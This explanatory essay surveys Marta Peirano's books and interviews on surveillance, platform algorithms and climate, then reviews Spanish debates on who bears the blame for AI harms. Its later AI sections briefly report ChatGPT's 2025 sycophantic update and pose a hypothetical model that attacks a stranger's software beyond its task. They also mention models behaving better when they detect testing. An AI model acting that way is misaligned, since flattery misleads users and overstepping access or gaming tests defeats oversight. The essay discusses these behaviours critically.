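# Marta Peirano's columns in El País on platforms, algorithms and artificial intelligence

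## Who is Marta Peirano, and when did the El País column begin?

Marta Peirano (Madrid, 1975) is a Spanish journalist and essayist who writes about technology and power in books, on the radio and in a column for the Madrid daily *El País*. She makes most of her argument in two of her books. *El enemigo conoce el sistema* ("The enemy knows the system", 2019) presents the internet as a system for collecting data on its users. *Contra el futuro* ("Against the future", 2022) is about the climate crisis and the people who hope to sell machines to address it or escape it by leaving Earth.

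Before *El País*, Peirano was head of culture at the daily *ADN*, according to CCCB's *Marta Peirano*, a biographical note from Barcelona's centre for contemporary culture. CCCB Lab's *Marta Peirano*, from the same institution, lists her as a founder of the paper. In 2015 she joined the online newspaper eldiario.es, where she ran culture and technology and later became deputy editor. She also founded Berlin branches of CryptoParty and Hacks/Hackers, which Hay Festival's *Marta Peirano in conversation with Alejandro Santos* describes as initiatives on internet privacy and security. She presented a weekly slot on technopolitics for Spanish National Radio and joined a working group on cyberdefence at CESEDEN, the Spanish armed forces' centre for advanced studies. Her 2015 book, *El pequeño libro rojo del activista en la red*, is a cryptography manual for journalists with a foreword by Edward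 Snowden, the contractor who leaked the files of the US National Security Agency.

### Dating the column

According to CCCB Lab's undated note, which already includes the 2019 book, Peirano had been deputy editor of eldiario.es for two years and worked "on a regular basis" with *El País*, but regular work for a newspaper needn't mean a signed column. Werkleitz's *Marta Peirano*, a note from a German media arts organisation, is just as vague, listing *El País* among the outlets she works for. It is also undated, but it gives the 2015 and 2019 books as her latest, so it probably predates *Contra el futuro*.

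Peirano's column had certainly begun by 5 November 2023, when the Peruvian daily *La República* ran an interview in which Ezzio Ramos (2023) introduced her as an *El País* columnist. CCCB used the same description in a note last updated on 1 March 2024, and Aksioma's *Marta Peirano*, an undated biography from a Slovenian art institute where she curated a series of talks, also uses it. The column most likely began between 2019 and late 2023. The later limit is firm, but the earlier one is less certain because a regular contributor in 2019 may well have had a column that the writer of the biography didn't call one.

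None of the columns were read for this account, which relies on interviews and on notes by institutions that have hosted Peirano. It therefore can't show what the first column was about, how long the columns are, how often and in which section they appear, whether they still run in late 2026, or whether Peirano argues in them as she does in her books.

### Some terms

A platform is an online service, such as Facebook, X or TikTok, that carries other people's content and sets the terms on which anyone sees it. That control over what people see makes platforms a political issue. In their published conversation *Pensar la ruptura y las alternativas al capitalismo de plataformas* (2023), Peirano and the Dutch media theorist Geert Lovink discuss platforms as places run by rules that no public institution has mediated and no administration monitors. A newspaper also decides what goes on its front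 page, but it is legally responsible for what it prints, and every reader gets the same front page.

A platform's recommendation algorithm is software that chooses and orders much of what each user sees, usually by predicting what that user will respond to. The response might be clicking, leaving an angry comment or watching another thirty seconds of a video. The prediction can be accurate even if nobody knows why the user responded.

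The attention economy is a market in which services compete for users' time and sell access to it, mainly to advertisers. Surveillance capitalism is the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff's name for making money by collecting data on people's behaviour in order to predict and influence it. Commercial television belongs to the attention economy but hardly to surveillance capitalism, because a broadcaster can sell an audience without knowing who is in it. Introductions to Peirano label the 2019 book differently. CCCB uses "surveillance capitalism", *Marta Peirano*, from the Gijón art centre LABoral, uses "platform capitalism", and Werkleitz uses "digital feudalism". Her own answers in interviews are closest to surveillance capitalism, because she keeps returning to the data.

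Technological sovereignty is the ability of a country or community to run its essential digital services without depending on foreign companies. Peirano understands it in quite physical terms. When Adolfo Moreno (2019) interviewed her for the Spanish magazine *La Marea* and asked what she would do first as European commissioner for industry, she said she would help European companies lay fibre where there was none, or make it easier for rural cooperatives to lay their own. This programme is easy to defend, and modest for someone who describes the system in such dark terms.

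### *El enemigo conoce el sistema*

The title echoes a maxim of cryptography, usually credited to the mathematician Claude Shannon, that a cipher should be designed on the assumption that the enemy knows how it works. In Peirano's version, the users don't know how the system works. She told Moreno that people discuss the internet in words invented by marketing agencies, and that those words now obscure the system from the public, which she thinks is deliberate. Her favourite example is "the cloud", which makes people picture data floating in an ether rather than infrastructure that somebody owns.

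She added that the owners of this infrastructure laid it out for control and for recording data, not for efficiency. That is doubtful as an account of how messages travel, because network operators choose routes largely by cost and by their contracts with one another. This is inefficient in its own way, but it isn't surveillance. The claim fits the services built on top of the network much better, and the book is mainly about those services.

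CCCB summarizes the book as linking mobile phone addiction to the data-mining industry, and that industry to the control and manipulation of the masses. When Moreno suggested to Peirano that companies design social networks to be addictive, she partly disagreed. She said companies design them to extract data, and addiction is a tool for that because extraction requires people to stay at the screen for as long as possible. If she is right, a calmer app that records just as much about its users is hardly an improvement, and a campaign against screen time misses most of the problem.

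Peirano gave Moreno two reasons why people put up with being watched. Platforms work hard to make it look banal, like a private matter between you and Facebook that also produces some anonymous statistics. People are also hooked on what they get in return.

Peirano is less careful about scale. When asked whether surveillance was the most powerful sector of the economy, she said that the most valuable companies on the market were all in the business of surveillance or data extraction. But Apple and Microsoft, which were at or near the top of that list in 2019, earned most of their money from devices and software. She also said that Amazon's shop was a disguise for its real business, the hosting arm Amazon Web Services, which by her last check hosted 46% of the Western world. That figure is plausible as a share of the market for rented computing, but much less plausible as a share of the internet.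 Her general point, that a great deal of other companies' business runs on Amazon's machines, would hold even if the figure were lower.

### From a garage camera to control

Peirano's best example of how data becomes power over people, which she gave Moreno while discussing the book, starts with a garage.

Peirano gives the example of someone who wants to protect a car in a garage. The owner can pay an alarm company or get an Amazon camera that, in her caricature, costs four dollars and is free for the first eighty months. The owner chooses the camera, which is sensible.

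The camera connects to a facial recognition system. Without one, someone has to watch hours of uneventful driveway footage. Software that can put names to faces turns the recording into a list of who came past and when, which anyone with access can search.

Then the neighbours buy a camera as well. Each household has decided only about its own garage, but all the cameras send their footage to the same company, which ends up with what Peirano calls hundreds of billions of eyes working for it for nothing. The figure is rhetorical, since it would mean dozens of eyes for every person alive. She compares this to Blogger, Google's free blogging service, where she says people who thought they were publishing were working unpaid for Google.

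The last step concerns people who bought nothing, such as passers-by, who can't tell which cameras are running or who will look at the pictures. Peirano compares their situation to the panopticon, the prison that Jeremy Bentham designed in the eighteenth century so that inmates would never know whether a guard was looking and would behave as though one always was. She had made the same point in a talk at a TED event in 2015, saying that we don't behave the same way when we know someone is watching.

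Peirano's own account creates a problem for that step. A panopticon disciplines only people who know they are in one. If the platforms have made surveillance feel banal, most passers-by won't think about the cameras or change how they walk down the street, so the influence must work in some other way.

She describes two routes to mass influence, one of which is pleasure. She told Moreno that China is George Orwell's *1984*, where the punishments are real, and the West is Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where people stay docile because they like what they get. She sees the same aim behind both, control of the population. China's social credit system interests her because it re-educates citizens as well as watching them, by telling them when they have behaved well or badly, and she says it uses no technology that the West isn't also installing. In the West, the addictive app's feed takes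 the place of the prison guard. Pleasure is the more plausible route to mass influence, but the interview gives no evidence that the feed changes what anyone believes or how they vote. According to Hay Festival's summary, the book gives an account of "the control of democratic processes", which is the part of the argument that most needs evidence.

The other route is force. Moreno asked what Donald Trump, then in his first term as US president, could do with Palantir, the data analysis company that Peter Thiel co-founded. Peirano replied that he could find people. She said his government had taken citizenship away from people who had held it for twenty years, and that thanks to Thiel it could locate them anywhere and put them in a detention centre for immigrants. She cited no case or figure linking Palantir to those people. Still, the mechanism is simple and doesn't depend on any theory of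 persuasion. Officials can find people using records they left behind for other reasons, such as card payments and journeys.

Her remedies match this second route better than the first. She told Moreno that citizens should demand that governments secure sovereignty over infrastructure and enforce data protection law, above all against cameras linked to facial recognition. She is less concerned with what each person does with their own apps.

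### *Contra el futuro*

Peirano says her book about the climate continues her earlier subject. In 2019 she had already told Moreno that *El enemigo conoce el sistema* was a book about climate change, because companies were building the surveillance apparatus in anticipation of it. She predicted that large numbers of desperate people would be on the move, water would run short, and whoever could track the people and meter the water would be in charge. She also imagined the owners planning to get rid of the "rabble" and start again. Peirano moves from saying that companies stand to gain from a crisis to saying that they are deliberately preparing for one, with little support for the second claim.

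Three years later she explained the link more soberly to Elisenda Pallarés (2022), in an interview for *La Marea*'s climate magazine. She said she had argued for years that we spend our time and effort on technologies designed to control us and set us against each other, not to deal with the crisis we actually have. The 2019 book was about technologies for managing people. The new one, which could have been called "This is not a technical problem", would be about technologies for managing the climate.

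CCCB describes the book as a critique of climate technologies and apocalyptic stories, but Peirano is more moderate about the technologies than that suggests. She told Pallarés that we desperately need carbon-capture machines to work. She objects to the belief that once they do, everyone can go on consuming as before. She gave ocean acidification, which she considers the fundamental problem, as an example of what the machines would leave unsolved, but it's a poor example. The oceans acidify because they absorb carbon dioxide, so machines that removed enough of it from the air would help there too. Acidification is a much better argument against schemes to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, which don't remove carbon dioxide.

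The apocalyptic stories are mostly about leaving Earth. Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos say the planet is getting too small, which Peirano finds hypocritical from men who travel by private jet. She told Pallarés that there is room for everyone alive, but not for more Jeff Bezoses. In her reading, they are selling "a future without a guillotine", a gated community in orbit for rich people and servants that the poor cannot reach. Hay Festival's *Marta Peirano in conversation with Patricia Pinto* (2023) gives her name for this arrangement, "climate feudalism".

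She is equally critical of despair. Pallarés reminded her of a line she quotes from the critic Fredric Jameson, that it is easier to imagine the end of the world than the end of capitalism. Peirano answered that, in that case, we should stop calling the climate crisis insoluble and admit that we don't think it's worth solving. She gave the example of bacon, saying people talk as if they would rather die than give up meat. She thinks giving it up would cost nothing and would free an enormous amount of land that could absorb carbon better than carbon-capture machines do.

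Peirano's demand that everyone stop eating meat is hard to reconcile with her argument that companies use guilt to keep consumers quiet, because the demand also falls on consumers. She says the carbon footprint is a marketing campaign by the oil company BP, which works by making anyone who drives a car feel too compromised to criticise BP. (BP did popularise the phrase, though academics were already measuring ecological footprints in the 1990s.) Peirano would presumably answer that she wants people to act together, which fits the rest of the book's programme and her remark to Pallarés that "those who save us are our neighbours". She borrows the philosopher William James's idea of using the discipline and comradeship of military training for a civic purpose, and calls the result a "civil army" against climate change.

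Peirano's most concrete proposal is a smart water meter in every home. She wants people to follow their water use as closely as cryptocurrency investors follow prices, and the residents of a building to be able to see whether they are paying for a leak. Cape Town had faced the prospect of its taps running dry, and she credits its escape to a public that learned to manage water together.

For Peirano, a water meter in every home differs from the surveillance the 2019 book warns against because the residents manage the readings collectively and can use what they learn from them. The meter can still show when a family gets up and when it goes on holiday. LABoral describes her as imagining ways to turn the infrastructure of surveillance to the climate crisis, and the water meter is a small example. Whether it remains one depends on who ends up holding the data, which in practice could easily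 be a utility company that uses Amazon Web Services.

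## What do the columns argue about platforms and their algorithms?

This question has no direct answer without the texts of the columns. The closest substitute is the interview Peirano gave Ramos in November 2023. It shows that she had begun to put more weight on what users bring to the platforms than she had in her 2019 book.

Peirano told Ramos that she is interested in how people use technologies and infrastructure to exercise power over groups of any size. Her examples include a husband or wife who uses technology to watch a partner and children, and a government that watches its population in order to control one part of it. The war in Gaza was then a month old, and she said Israel, Hamas, the United States and the media empires were all using technology in this way, with differing aims. This idea of power is broader than the one in her 2019 book, where the owners of the infrastructure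 hold most of the power. It also covers people who own no infrastructure, such as a spouse who watches the family, and public ownership of the cables would do little to stop them.

### Disinformation as a symptom

When Ramos asked whether disinformation on social networks was the problem or a sign of something bigger, Peirano called it a symptom of deep inequality. She said people live in angry helplessness and stop caring about reality. They adopt whatever version of events confirms their anger and connects them with other angry people, and politicians such as Donald Trump let them express that anger. News becomes a way for frightened people to manage their emotions.

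This differs considerably from the 2019 argument, in which companies keep people at the screen and the data industry manipulates them. Here the users play a part too, because they want the false story. If that's right, deleting the story achieves little, since another will serve the same purpose. The recommendation algorithm also matters less, because it only has to find anger that already exists. But Peirano gave Ramos no evidence for the link with inequality, and plenty of comfortable people share false stories too.

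Peirano has long criticised fact-checking projects, which in her view don't stop disinformation, but she thinks they help people recognise patterns. She expects the falsehoods in Spain's elections to be very similar to those in Brazil's, so anyone who has looked at the Brazilian ones can prepare. She compares this to inoculation and says people need such "antibodies" to develop a media culture.

This is a sensible use for an archive of hoaxes, but it is hard to reconcile with her account of angry readers. Recognizing a familiar trick helps people who want to find out whether a story is true much more than it helps people who have stopped caring. The antibodies would mostly protect journalists and people who haven't made up their minds, which may still be worth the money.

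Peirano is hard on her own trade as well. She said journalism had been in crisis for the nearly thirty years she had worked in it. Newspapers had lost resources, dismissed experienced reporters and hired people who were perhaps better at moving content around social networks than at telling a false story from a true one. She advises young journalists to stop watching Twitter in the newsroom and learn to work with satellite data and with what they can find in online forums. She admires the architects, designers, artists and even musicians who now use digital tools to reconstruct events, such as what happened at a place where a bomb fell. (Forensic Architecture, a research group in London, is probably the best-known example.)

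### Minors

Speaking with Ramos, Peirano was fairly optimistic about the next generation. She said every new technology, from the telegraph to atomic energy, brings a period in which terrible things happen because people haven't yet learned to handle it. She compared this to a video game in which players die three or four times on the first screen, over small things, and learn the rules. The later screens are harder, but the skills from the first still help.

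She then raised a case that tests this optimism, in which boys in Spain had used AI to make pornographic images of dozens of their classmates, some only 11 years old. Everyone knew the images were fake, but Peirano said this did not lessen the degradation. This is the best point in the interview, because most worry about synthetic images concerns deception, and better fact-checking or a "made with AI" label would not have protected these victims.

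Her figures are weaker. She said that 99% of this synthetic content was non-consensual pornography, but numbers in that range come from counts of deepfake videos, in which software puts a real person's face on someone else's body. Most of what generative AI produces is text and harmless pictures.

She expects the next generation to do better, partly because the boys who do these things are being punished. She called them the sacrifice that teaches everyone else not to put a finger in the fire. She also wants adults to teach boys what such images do to a classmate, because adults understand the consequences and the boys are playing with tools too powerful for them.

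The second proposal is much better than the first. Punishment comes after the images have circulated, and in Spain children under 14 have no criminal responsibility. The video game comparison is also flawed, because the girls in the pictures weren't playing and can't start again as a player who dies on the first screen can. Peirano's argument leaves out the companies that offer the software, which is odd because she usually starts with them.

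### The end of the large networks

Ramos asked whether social networks faced more regulation or an anarchy of algorithms. Peirano answered that a cycle was ending, and she thought it evident that the time of Facebook, Instagram and Twitter was running out. Google was on trial in the United States for anticompetitive practices, and prosecutors from 41 states were pursuing Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, for knowingly harming children's mental health.

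This was wrong as a forecast about size. Meta reported about 3.1 billion daily users across its apps in autumn 2023 and about 3.5 billion two years later. The courts didn't break up Google or Meta either. A US judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, but in 2025 he declined to order a breakup. In November 2025 another judge, James Boasberg, rejected the US government's antitrust case against Meta.

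However, Boasberg's ruling partly supports a different version of her forecast. He noted that Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at posts from friends. Much of the rest goes to videos from strangers, which the recommendation algorithm picks. The companies have survived, but the social network as a place where people mainly keep up with friends has shrunk a great deal.

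Peirano feared that something close to this would come next. She told Ramos that one or more platforms would still know everything about us, but that we would no longer have the large groups in which people form relationships and organise social movements. She expected chatbots to take over. She described ChatGPT as a more specialised form of platform capitalism, in which a free or cheap service lets people do something they couldn't do before and its owner keeps their data. In her account, ChatGPT gets people's most intimate thoughts, whereas the older platforms had their communications. She said nobody needs a million followers once they have a voice that listens and understands them, and she saw an epidemic of loneliness that would make such a voice attractive.

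Peirano doesn't say so, but if losing the large groups makes the new era darker, then the platforms she had spent years attacking also gave people something of political value. Describing platforms as machines for control makes it hard to explain why anyone should miss them.

When Ramos asked what small acts of resistance were open to ordinary citizens, Peirano suggested walking down the street and talking to the neighbours. For twenty years, she said, technology had pulled people away from where they physically are and connected them to a community that seems closer but exists only on the platform. She wants people to meet neighbours of other ages and interests and find out why they make different choices. Because the question was about small acts, her answer doesn't mean she had given up on the much larger measures she had called for in 2019, such as fibre networks and data protection enforcement.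 She was about to discuss technological sovereignty, among other subjects, at the Hay Festival in Arequipa.

### Do feeds change what people think?

Field experiments are the best test of the 2019 book's claim about mass manipulation. Researchers randomly assign real users to the platform's ranked feed or to a chronological one, which shows the newest posts first, and later compare the groups' attitudes.

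The largest experiments of this kind took place during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, worked with Meta and studied more than 20,000 users on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram. Users who were given a chronological feed for three months spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. The researchers found no significant effect on issue polarisation, hostility between the parties or political knowledge.

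This counts against the idea that the feed steers voters directly. But people stayed longer when the algorithm chose the posts, which is good evidence for what Peirano told Moreno about addiction.

The null result has two weaknesses. Bagchi, Menczer, Lundquist and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election. So the ranked feed in the comparison contained less misinformation than usual. The participants had also used ranked feeds for years, and three months without one may be too short to undo any effect the algorithm had already had.

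An experiment on X supports that second objection. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active US users to one feed or the other for seven weeks in 2023. A scientist who assessed the work for Science Media Centre España, which gathers expert reactions to new research, praised the researchers for also analysing the posts the algorithm displayed.

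People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one shifted towards conservative positions. They became about five percentage points more likely to prioritise issues Republicans stress, such as crime and immigration, and about seven points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. The researchers attribute this to the ranked feed leading people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the algorithm was gone. That would help explain why Guess and colleagues found so little effect when they switched the algorithm off.

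Even on X, the feed did not change people's party affiliation or their hostility towards the other side. The shifts were moderate and concerned current issues. They fall far short of control of the masses, but shifts of this size could matter in a close election if they changed how people voted.

It's also unclear how widely the result applies. The experiment covered only people who already used X frequently. Another reaction published by Science Media Centre España noted that X's algorithm is opaque and keeps changing. The same reaction suggested that the algorithm pushes traditional media out of view and that more radical voices fill the gap. If that's right, the effect would depend on who is loudest in a given country and needn't be conservative everywhere. Nobody knows what the same experiment would find in Spain.

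Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of partisan hostility more directly in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They used a browser extension, which didn't require the company's permission, to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US campaign. Some participants saw fewer posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and others saw more. Feelings about the opposing party warmed by about two points on a 100-point scale among those who saw fewer such posts, and cooled by about as much among those who saw more.

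The two-point effect is small, but the experiment lasted only ten days. The result also complicates what Peirano told Ramos. If a change in the feed alone can make people angrier, disinformation and hostility can't be only symptoms of inequality, because inequality among the participants didn't change in those ten days. Inequality may still explain why there was so much anger to begin with, but no feed experiment can test that.

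According to Telos, a magazine published by Fundación Telefónica, emotions such as indignation and fear prompt an immediate response, and hostility towards an opposing group predicts interaction especially well. An algorithm that predicts responses will therefore tend to select hostile posts, even if the company that runs it doesn't want people to be angry. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one and found that the ranked feed showed more hostile posts. They also found that users didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm chose for them.

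The evidence fits Peirano's point about data extraction much better than her claim that these technologies are designed for control. An owner could bias a feed on purpose, and the experiment on X can't rule out that this happened, but a platform designed only to increase clicks would also produce plenty of hostility by accident.

All these experiments compare people with different feeds inside one society, so they miss any effect the platforms have on everyone at once. This limitation favours Peirano. She complained to Ramos that newspapers hire for skill at moving content on social networks. If they do, people with chronological feeds read those newspapers too, as do people who have never opened an account.

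## What do the columns argue about artificial intelligence?

The November 2023 interview with Ramos is again the best available guide. In it Peirano places the danger of AI in the companies that own it and the people who use it, rather than in the systems themselves. I found nothing on her views of the EU's AI Act, copyright, data centres, AI weapons, the current debate about slowing AI down, or warnings that AI could wipe out humanity, though she may well have written about all of them.

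Technological sovereignty would help with the danger in her ChatGPT example, which comes from the owner keeping what people confide, since a European chatbot under strict data law could keep much less. It would do little about the fake pornographic pictures of schoolgirls. The danger there comes from the boys who made them, and a European image generator can produce such pictures as well as an American one.

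Neither example covers harm that comes from how a system behaves. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. The company said this was unintended and happened partly because it had begun to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people like answers that agree with them.

Peirano fears a voice that listens to lonely people and understands them. A chatbot that tells them they are right about everything could do just as much damage even if its owner deleted every conversation. Her objection to data collection doesn't address that problem, but her suspicion of the business partly does, because a company that wants customers to come back has a reason to train its chatbot on what pleases them.

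### The case against the owners

Other Spanish writers blame the owners more directly. One is Antonio Diéguez, a philosopher of science at the University of Málaga. According to the summary that the magazine *Letras Libres* published with his essay *Contener a Silicon Valley y otros empeños difíciles* ("Containing Silicon Valley and other difficult undertakings"), Diéguez (2026) argues that the real danger is the elite that controls AI, and that this elite stirs up fear of an apocalypse so that governments will leave it unregulated.

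In *El apocalipsis*, an essay about the end of the world written that January, Diéguez (2026) recalls the interview in which the philosopher Martin Heidegger told *Der Spiegel* that technology had become so dominant that only a god could still save us. Diéguez writes that this sounded pessimistic and technophobic then, but that the magnates of Silicon Valley now tell us the same. Their god is presumably the machine they hope to build. Peirano makes a similar complaint about Musk and Bezos, who in her view talk about a doomed planet because they are selling a way to escape it. Diéguez's September essay attributes a more immediate purpose to the talk of doom.

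Fear usually leads to rules, which is a problem for Diéguez's claim that it keeps regulators away. People who are afraid of plane crashes, for example, want inspectors. Fear could plausibly keep regulators away in a few ways. Talk of a future catastrophe may distract politicians from what the companies are doing now, or persuade them that the technology is too dangerous and difficult for anyone but its makers to supervise. A company can also say that a hostile country will build the technology first if regulation slows the company down. A more familiar theory is that big companies want strict rules because smaller competitors can't afford to follow them, but that explains why a company would ask for regulation, not how fear would prevent it.

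The early lobbying record partly supports Peirano. It is good evidence that a company can publicly call for regulation while privately resisting it. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate to create an agency to license powerful AI. The same month he and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A few weeks later *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the AI Act.

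But when OpenAI wanted lighter rules, it played down the danger, as one would expect, rather than frightening officials. It told them that GPT-3, one of its models at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. The owners also disagree with one another. In September 2026 the left-wing online daily *Público* reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had distanced himself from AI catastrophism. Zuckerberg's position probably suits an owner who mainly wants to avoid regulation better than Altman's does.

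Even if Diéguez is right about the motive, that doesn't settle whether the warnings are true. Companies that sell burglar alarms profit from the fear of burglars, but burglaries do happen. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, also signed the 2023 statement. Bengio was a university professor, and Hinton had just left Google to speak freely about the risks.

Three columns that *Público* ran in the same week as Diéguez's essay also focus on the owners. San Román (2026), in *IA*, calls them "tecnototalitarios" and objects that they have bet humanity's future on AI without asking anyone and to the planet's detriment. This is a better argument than Diéguez's because it doesn't depend on what the owners secretly want. Even if they sincerely believed every warning they give, and AI turned out splendidly, a few companies would still have made the decision for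 everybody else.

Ferré (2026), in *Frankenstein y la IA*, complains that the owners tell us their fears as though the technology were the problem and they were not. Mary Shelley's novel only partly supports this complaint. Victor Frankenstein is certainly to blame, since he makes the creature and abandons it, but his guilt does not protect the people it kills, whose deaths he never wanted.

The third column is about what to do instead. In *La IA, sus amos y nosotros*, Batalla (2026) concedes that dreaming of a socialist AI may be too naive, but thinks it is no more naive than dreaming of socialism in general. His idea suggests a test of the whole position. If the danger lay only in the owners, it should disappear if the same system passed from a company to a public body with no interest in profit.

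### When nobody intends the harm

The danger would remain under public ownership if a system can do harm that its owner never wanted. For example, a public body might tell a model to look for weaknesses in the body's own network, and the model might attack a stranger's software because that is a quicker way in. Nobody at the public body would have intended the attack or stood to gain from it, so neither greed nor a wish for power would explain it.

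This case is hypothetical, but ChatGPT did flatter its users. A public owner could have made the same mistake, because it would also want satisfied users and might well train the model on their ratings.

A defender of Diéguez could fairly answer that people would still be to blame, since they chose how to train the model and gave it access to the internet. But those choices can be honest mistakes, which taking power away from an elite does nothing to prevent.

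So a change of owner wouldn't be enough, and a socialist AI would need testing like any other. Even testing has limits, because a model that behaves well when it detects a test may behave worse at other times. San Román's objection is still valid, though, and the need for testing strengthens the case against the owners in one respect. Companies decide what to build and when to release it, and a company racing its competitors has less time to look for such behaviour. People who worry about the owners and people who worry about the systems should both want somebody outside the company to have time to look for it.

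Concerns about concentrated power and about what the models might do lead to conflicting remedies. If companies published their models, others could run and change them without permission, which is a good reason for anyone who mainly fears concentrated power to support publication. But nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it, so anyone who mainly fears what the models might do has good reason to object. Licensing would make the most powerful systems easier to supervise but leave them in fewer hands. Peirano's call for technological sovereignty fits the concern about concentrated power. If a Spanish cooperative owned a model and ran it on its own machines, the data would stay there, but the model could still attack other people's software.

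### Rules for people

Carlos López Blanco, a former Spanish secretary of state for telecommunications, takes a calmer view than Diéguez. His *Manual de supervivencia a la Inteligencia Artificial*, published in the April 2024 issue of *Letras Libres*, offers readers a guide to keeping a clear head amid the alarm about AI (López Blanco, 2024). He said there that videos made by Sora, then OpenAI's new video generator, were obviously artificial, but that is no longer a safe assumption.

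López Blanco's later essay, *La inteligencia artificial* (2026), makes a claim about responsibility that should last better. According to the magazine's summary, the essay argues that the risks come from the judgement of those who design, launch and manage AI, not from any supposed will of the machines, and that regulation should therefore apply to people rather than algorithms.

López Blanco and Diéguez both blame people, but López Blanco blames poor judgement, while Diéguez blames an elite that deceives the public to escape control. Training, professional standards and the threat of a lawsuit can reduce poor judgement. Such an elite will get around all of those, so the remedy would have to take away some of its power. López Blanco's explanation fits the hypothetical attack on a stranger's software more easily, because somebody would have decided to give the model internet access. It also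 doesn't require the machine to have a will, since the attack would do the same damage either way.

In one sense he is right, since nobody can fine an algorithm. The AI Act already works as he proposes, placing duties on the people or organisations that develop AI ("providers") or use it in their work ("deployers"). But many of the duties concern the system. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, including by trying to provoke bad behaviour, and must reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The preamble lists unintended problems of control among those risks. If the law ignored the algorithm, regulators could not tell whether the provider's judgement had been good.

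Even people with good judgement can release a system that does something none of them foresaw, and a rule that punishes only carelessness would leave the victim without compensation. The EU's revised product liability directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, partly addresses this problem. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer pay for damage caused by a defect, even when the manufacturer was not at fault.

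That rule governs people regardless of their motives, so Diéguez and López Blanco could both support it. But it has a large gap. Unless a country decides otherwise, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This exception may be generous for AI, because its makers often can't explain why a model behaves as it does. Compensation also comes after the damage, so while it is a reasonable remedy for a harmful chatbot, it wouldn't remedy the catastrophe that the 2023 statement warned about.

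A rule for people also has to specify whom it covers. López Blanco's list, which runs from those who design AI to those who manage it, would add the makers of the software, whom Peirano leaves out of her account of the schoolgirls. But the list should also include people like the boys in her example, who hadn't designed, launched or managed anything.
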